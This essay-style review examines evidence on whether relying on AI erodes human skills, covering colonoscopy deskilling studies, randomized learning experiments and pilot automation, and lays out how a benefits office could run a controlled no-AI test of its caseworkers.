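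The adjustment can't account for information the centres didn't record. The reason for the examination was unknown for 35% of patients before and 40% after. This matters because patients returning for a check after earlier growths are much more likely to have new ones. Zhou (2025), reviewing the study in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, concludes that some of the difference probably still comes from the patients.

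A heavier workload may also have contributed to the decline in detection. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies at the centres rose from 795 to 1,382, and Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested that doctors may have been rushed or tired. The rise came mainly from Poland's suspension of its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed appointments for people on the waiting list. Because doctors were no longer doing screening examinations, their total workload may have grown much less than the number of diagnostic colonoscopies. But patients from a waiting list may differ from those seen earlier. The study also did not record how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they look for growths, so nobody can check whether they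 hurried.

The choice of which patients got AI is less of a worry, because the equipment switched the AI on and off automatically by date and doctors couldn't save it for difficult cases. Zhou points out that the paper doesn't make clear whether all the later patients examined without AI were randomly assigned. Even if they were, randomization would make AI days comparable with non-AI days in the second period, but it wouldn't make the second period comparable with the first.

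The lack of a control group is the most serious weakness. On days with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which was also lower than the 28.4% before AI was introduced, although chance could explain that difference. A change in patients or working conditions would lower detection both with and without AI, but so would a loss of skill that the AI only partly made up for. Data from similar centres without AI could have separated these explanations, because a fall there too would have been evidence against AI as the cause.

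If the AI did cause the fall, trials of such systems may exaggerate their benefit. A trial that started after the AI arrived would have shown a gain of 2.9 percentage points, from 22.4% to 25.3%, even though the centres had done better than both figures before. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that published trials have exaggerated the benefit in this way. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without knowing whether the doctors in each control group had already used AI.

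It is also unclear which kind of deskilling the study found. Osmani doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. Doctors used to waiting for a box on the screen may search less actively when they know there won't be one. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed (0.062 before, 0.063 after), so the doctors may mostly have missed less dangerous growths. But advanced adenomas are rare, and the interval allows for a change of about half in either direction.

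In their reply to letters about the study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori say they meant it to generate hypotheses and that trials must now determine whether the effect is real. *Augmentation or erosion* classes the finding as a "signal", its term for results that rest on a single study or on a design open to other explanations.

### Studies that found no decline

Yuichi Mori also took part in a Norwegian study with a different result. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found a growth of at least 5 mm:

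| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. For the experienced doctors, the interval for the odds ratio was 0.76 to 1.12, which corresponds to a final rate of about 23% to 31%. The results therefore make a fall as steep as the Polish estimate unlikely, but they don't rule out a fall of 5 points.

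This study also had no control group. The less experienced doctors' final phase came about 17 months after their first, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of these seven doctors also performed 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase. The experienced doctors found no more growths with the AI than without it. They may never have relied on it, in which case their skills were unlikely to decline.

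Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the disagreement with the Polish study. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. But a Japanese study by Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, casts doubt on this. The researchers installed AI in half of one centre's examination rooms and followed the results for three years. The analysis covered 4,712 colonoscopies by 53 doctors, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026).

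Those doctors also alternated between working with and without AI, yet their detection rate without it did not fall, and doctors who had started with high rates improved. *Reply to Henry and East* acknowledges that this could be skill learned from the AI, and that the design makes it hard to separate such learning from the AI's direct effect. Three years of ordinary practice could also raise a doctor's detection rate. Since every doctor used the AI, the study can't show whether they would have improved more without it.

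### Learning with AI

The evidence on learners is stronger, because researchers can randomly assign who gets AI. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, ran an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students. Some practised with a chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version designed to give hints instead of answers, and the rest without AI. Compared with practising without AI, grades on the practice problems were 48% higher with the ordinary chatbot and 127% higher with the hint version. On a later exam taken without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, while the hint version largely avoided this harm.

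Professionals learning something new showed a similar pattern. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 software engineers, most of them junior, as they wrote code with a programming library they had never used. Half had an AI assistant, and everyone could search the web. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, reports that the AI group averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards and the other group 67%. The AI group did particularly badly at finding errors in code, the skill they would need to check an AI's work. According to Engineer's Codex, the median time was about 19.5 minutes with AI and 23 without, a difference that chance could explain.

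Anthropic, where Shen and Tamkin did the research, says that engineers who asked the assistant for explanations, or asked it conceptual questions while writing the code themselves, learned more. This fits the success of the hint version in mathematics. But the engineers chose how to use the assistant, and the more curious or able ones may have asked more questions. The quiz also came right after one short task, so the trial can't show whether the gap would last through months of work.

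Some of the harm may be that people become less willing to try. In one experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 168 people answered reading-comprehension problems, and half of them had AI at first. On the last three problems, which everyone answered without AI, the people who had started with AI solved 76% and the others solved 89%. Those who had started with AI also skipped 8% of these problems. Even if the others skipped none, skipping would explain only 8 of the 13 points, so at least 5 came from wrong answers. An office that runs a no-AI test should count the claims that caseworkers pass to someone else separately from those they get wrong.

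Scores achieved with AI are a poor substitute for testing people without it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) had people solve logic puzzles before, during and after a period in which they could pay for AI help. People who had asked for help did worse once it was gone, and predictions based on their assisted scores were too high. The researchers controlled the price of help but not who asked for it, so part of the difference may be because people who found the puzzles hard were more likely to ask.

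### Which parts of a skill fade

Experts may keep one part of a skill and lose another. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. Even pilots who said they rarely practised could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well. The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that goes with hand-flying, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising a failed instrument. Those whose thoughts wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

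The experiment did not test the same pilots before they had automation, so it can't establish how much skill they had lost. Automation may also weaken manual skill, and Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori cite a later aviation study as evidence that it does. But the distinction is still useful for designing a test. A caseworker may still calculate an award correctly after two years with the model, yet no longer notice that a bank statement doesn't fit the claimed address. The office should separately score the calculation, the spotting of missing or conflicting evidence, and the choice of what to ask the claimant.

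There is little information about longer periods. Lenharo describes a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila of accountants who had used automated software that didn't use AI for more than a decade. When their firm removed the software, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This is closer to a true loss of skill than anything in the colonoscopy studies, but the study covered only one group of accountants and had no comparison group.

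### A test an office can run

Suppose the benefits office has 40 caseworkers. It randomly chooses 20 to start using the model in January and has the other 20 wait a year. Everyone decides 50 closed claims without AI just before the launch, and another 50 a year later, before the second group starts:

| | Before launch | A year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started in January | 82% | 77% | −5 points |
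| Waited a year | 81% | 79% | −2 points |

effect of using the model = −5 − (−2) = −3 points

The waiting group got worse without using the model, perhaps because a new rule on self-employed earnings confused everyone. Subtracting the waiting group's change from the January group's removes that trend. Without the waiting group, the office would have attributed the January group's entire 5-point drop to the model. If it had compared only the final scores, it would have found a loss of 2 points, because the January group started slightly ahead.

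The subtraction is valid only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the model. Random assignment makes that plausible, but the groups could still change by different amounts if, for example, the January group's best supervisor retires in March. Two rounds of testing before the launch would show whether the groups were already changing at different rates.

A small decline is hard to detect. Each percentage in the table comes from 1,000 decisions, and the interval around the 3-point loss is about ±5 points, so the office couldn't be sure that the model had done any harm. With tests of this size, the office has an 80% chance of detecting a loss of about 7 points. At half an hour per claim, each test already takes 25 hours of every caseworker's time. The office could spread the claims over several months and combine the results.

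Caseworkers may remember files they have seen, so the second test should use different ones. The office can build two sets of 50 files that unaided staff at another office found equally hard. Half of each group takes set A first and set B second, and the other half does the reverse, so any remaining difference in difficulty cancels out.

People may try harder in a test, so the office should also turn the model off for a random sample of daily claims, as Engstrom and Ho proposed. If test scores hold steady while accuracy on those daily claims drops, caseworkers still have the skill but have changed their habits. If both drop, they have probably lost some skill. Letting them practise for a day and testing them again would help distinguish rustiness from a more lasting loss.

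Keeping a group without AI has drawbacks. Developers in METR's study increasingly refused to work without it, and caseworkers in the waiting group may turn to a public chatbot. If the model's advice helps, claimants assigned to the waiting group also get worse decisions, with ten more errors per 1,000 claims in the running example. Delaying access for a year is easier to defend than banning it permanently, but once the waiting group starts using the model, the office has no comparison group. It could extend the comparison by randomly choosing a few caseworkers to wait longer.

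New staff need a separate test because they have no earlier performance to compare against. The office could randomly assign half of its recruits to work without the model for their first six months, then test all the recruits without it at the end of the year.

### Scheduled practice without AI

A common proposal is to make people practise without AI. In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend scheduled work or simulation with the AI turned off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. In another letter to the journal, Levartovsky and Kopylov call for sessions without AI for trainees.

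The Polish figures are a reason for caution about this remedy. After the AI arrived, doctors still performed 648 of the 1,382 examinations, nearly half, without it. If the AI caused the fall in detection, working without it that often did not prevent the fall. Practice might work better if people found out afterwards what they had missed, which doctors rarely do in an ordinary colonoscopy. Mori told Lenharo that there is no established solution to deskilling yet. The office can test whether practice with feedback helps by giving a random half of its caseworkers a monthly session of closed claims without AI, followed by the right answers, and comparing the two halves on the next no-AI test.

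Hospitals have started to act without waiting for such evidence. In a survey of US health workers published in June 2026, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI, according to Lenharo. Dyrda (2026) reports in *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* that Banner Health, an American hospital group, reviews every AI tool before it reaches trainees. By October, other hospitals were adding safeguards for physicians' skills and independent judgement, Diaz (2026) reports in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma*. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has published a curriculum for using AI safely. A review before launch can keep out a tool that does trainees' thinking for them, but hospitals can find out whether trainees learned only by testing them later without AI.

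### Whether a lost skill matters

Some doctors doubt that all of this effort is necessary. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth hospital system, once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. He says in Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, that the technology later improved enough for surgeons to handle many of those complications without open surgery. Van de Sande and colleagues compare AI with calculators and autopilot. They argue that doctors who practise one task less may give more attention to others, and that this is harmful only if an institution fails to preserve the skills it needs when the AI is unavailable or wrong.

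The usual argument for preserving unaided skills is that AI can become unavailable. Catherine Menon, a computer scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre, warns that a cyber-attack could leave clinicians working without AI and performing worse than they did before they had it. How much this matters depends on how often outages happen and whether the work can wait. If caseworkers' unaided accuracy has fallen by 5 points and the model is unavailable for 1% of claims, outages affect ten claims in every 1,000 and add half an error on average. The office could also hold those claims until the next day, which a hospital can't do with a patient who is having a stroke.

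The model's own errors can matter far more than outages because they occur every day. On the 1,000 closed claims, the model was wrong on 130, and staff kept the right answer on 63 of those. If a loss of skill reduced the 63 to 50, the office would make 13 more errors per 1,000 claims, 26 times as many as the outages would add. An institution that keeps people in the process to catch mistakes therefore has to protect the skills this requires, even if the model never goes down. If it has measured what they catch and found that they add nothing, it has much less reason to pay for practice.

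Taking responsibility for a decision also requires some skill. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) summarises an argument by the physicians Parsons and Rodman that doctors must remain responsible for treatment however accurate AI becomes, because someone has to weigh the patient's circumstances and accept the risk. A doctor might not need to be the best diagnostician to do this, but would struggle if they couldn't tell a sound diagnosis from a bad one.

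An office that lets the model decide every claim still needs some people who can decide claims without it. The senior adjudicators who supply the right answers for its audits learned the job before the office used the model. If their successors learn the job from the model, they may share its mistakes, and the audits will then count those mistakes as correct decisions.
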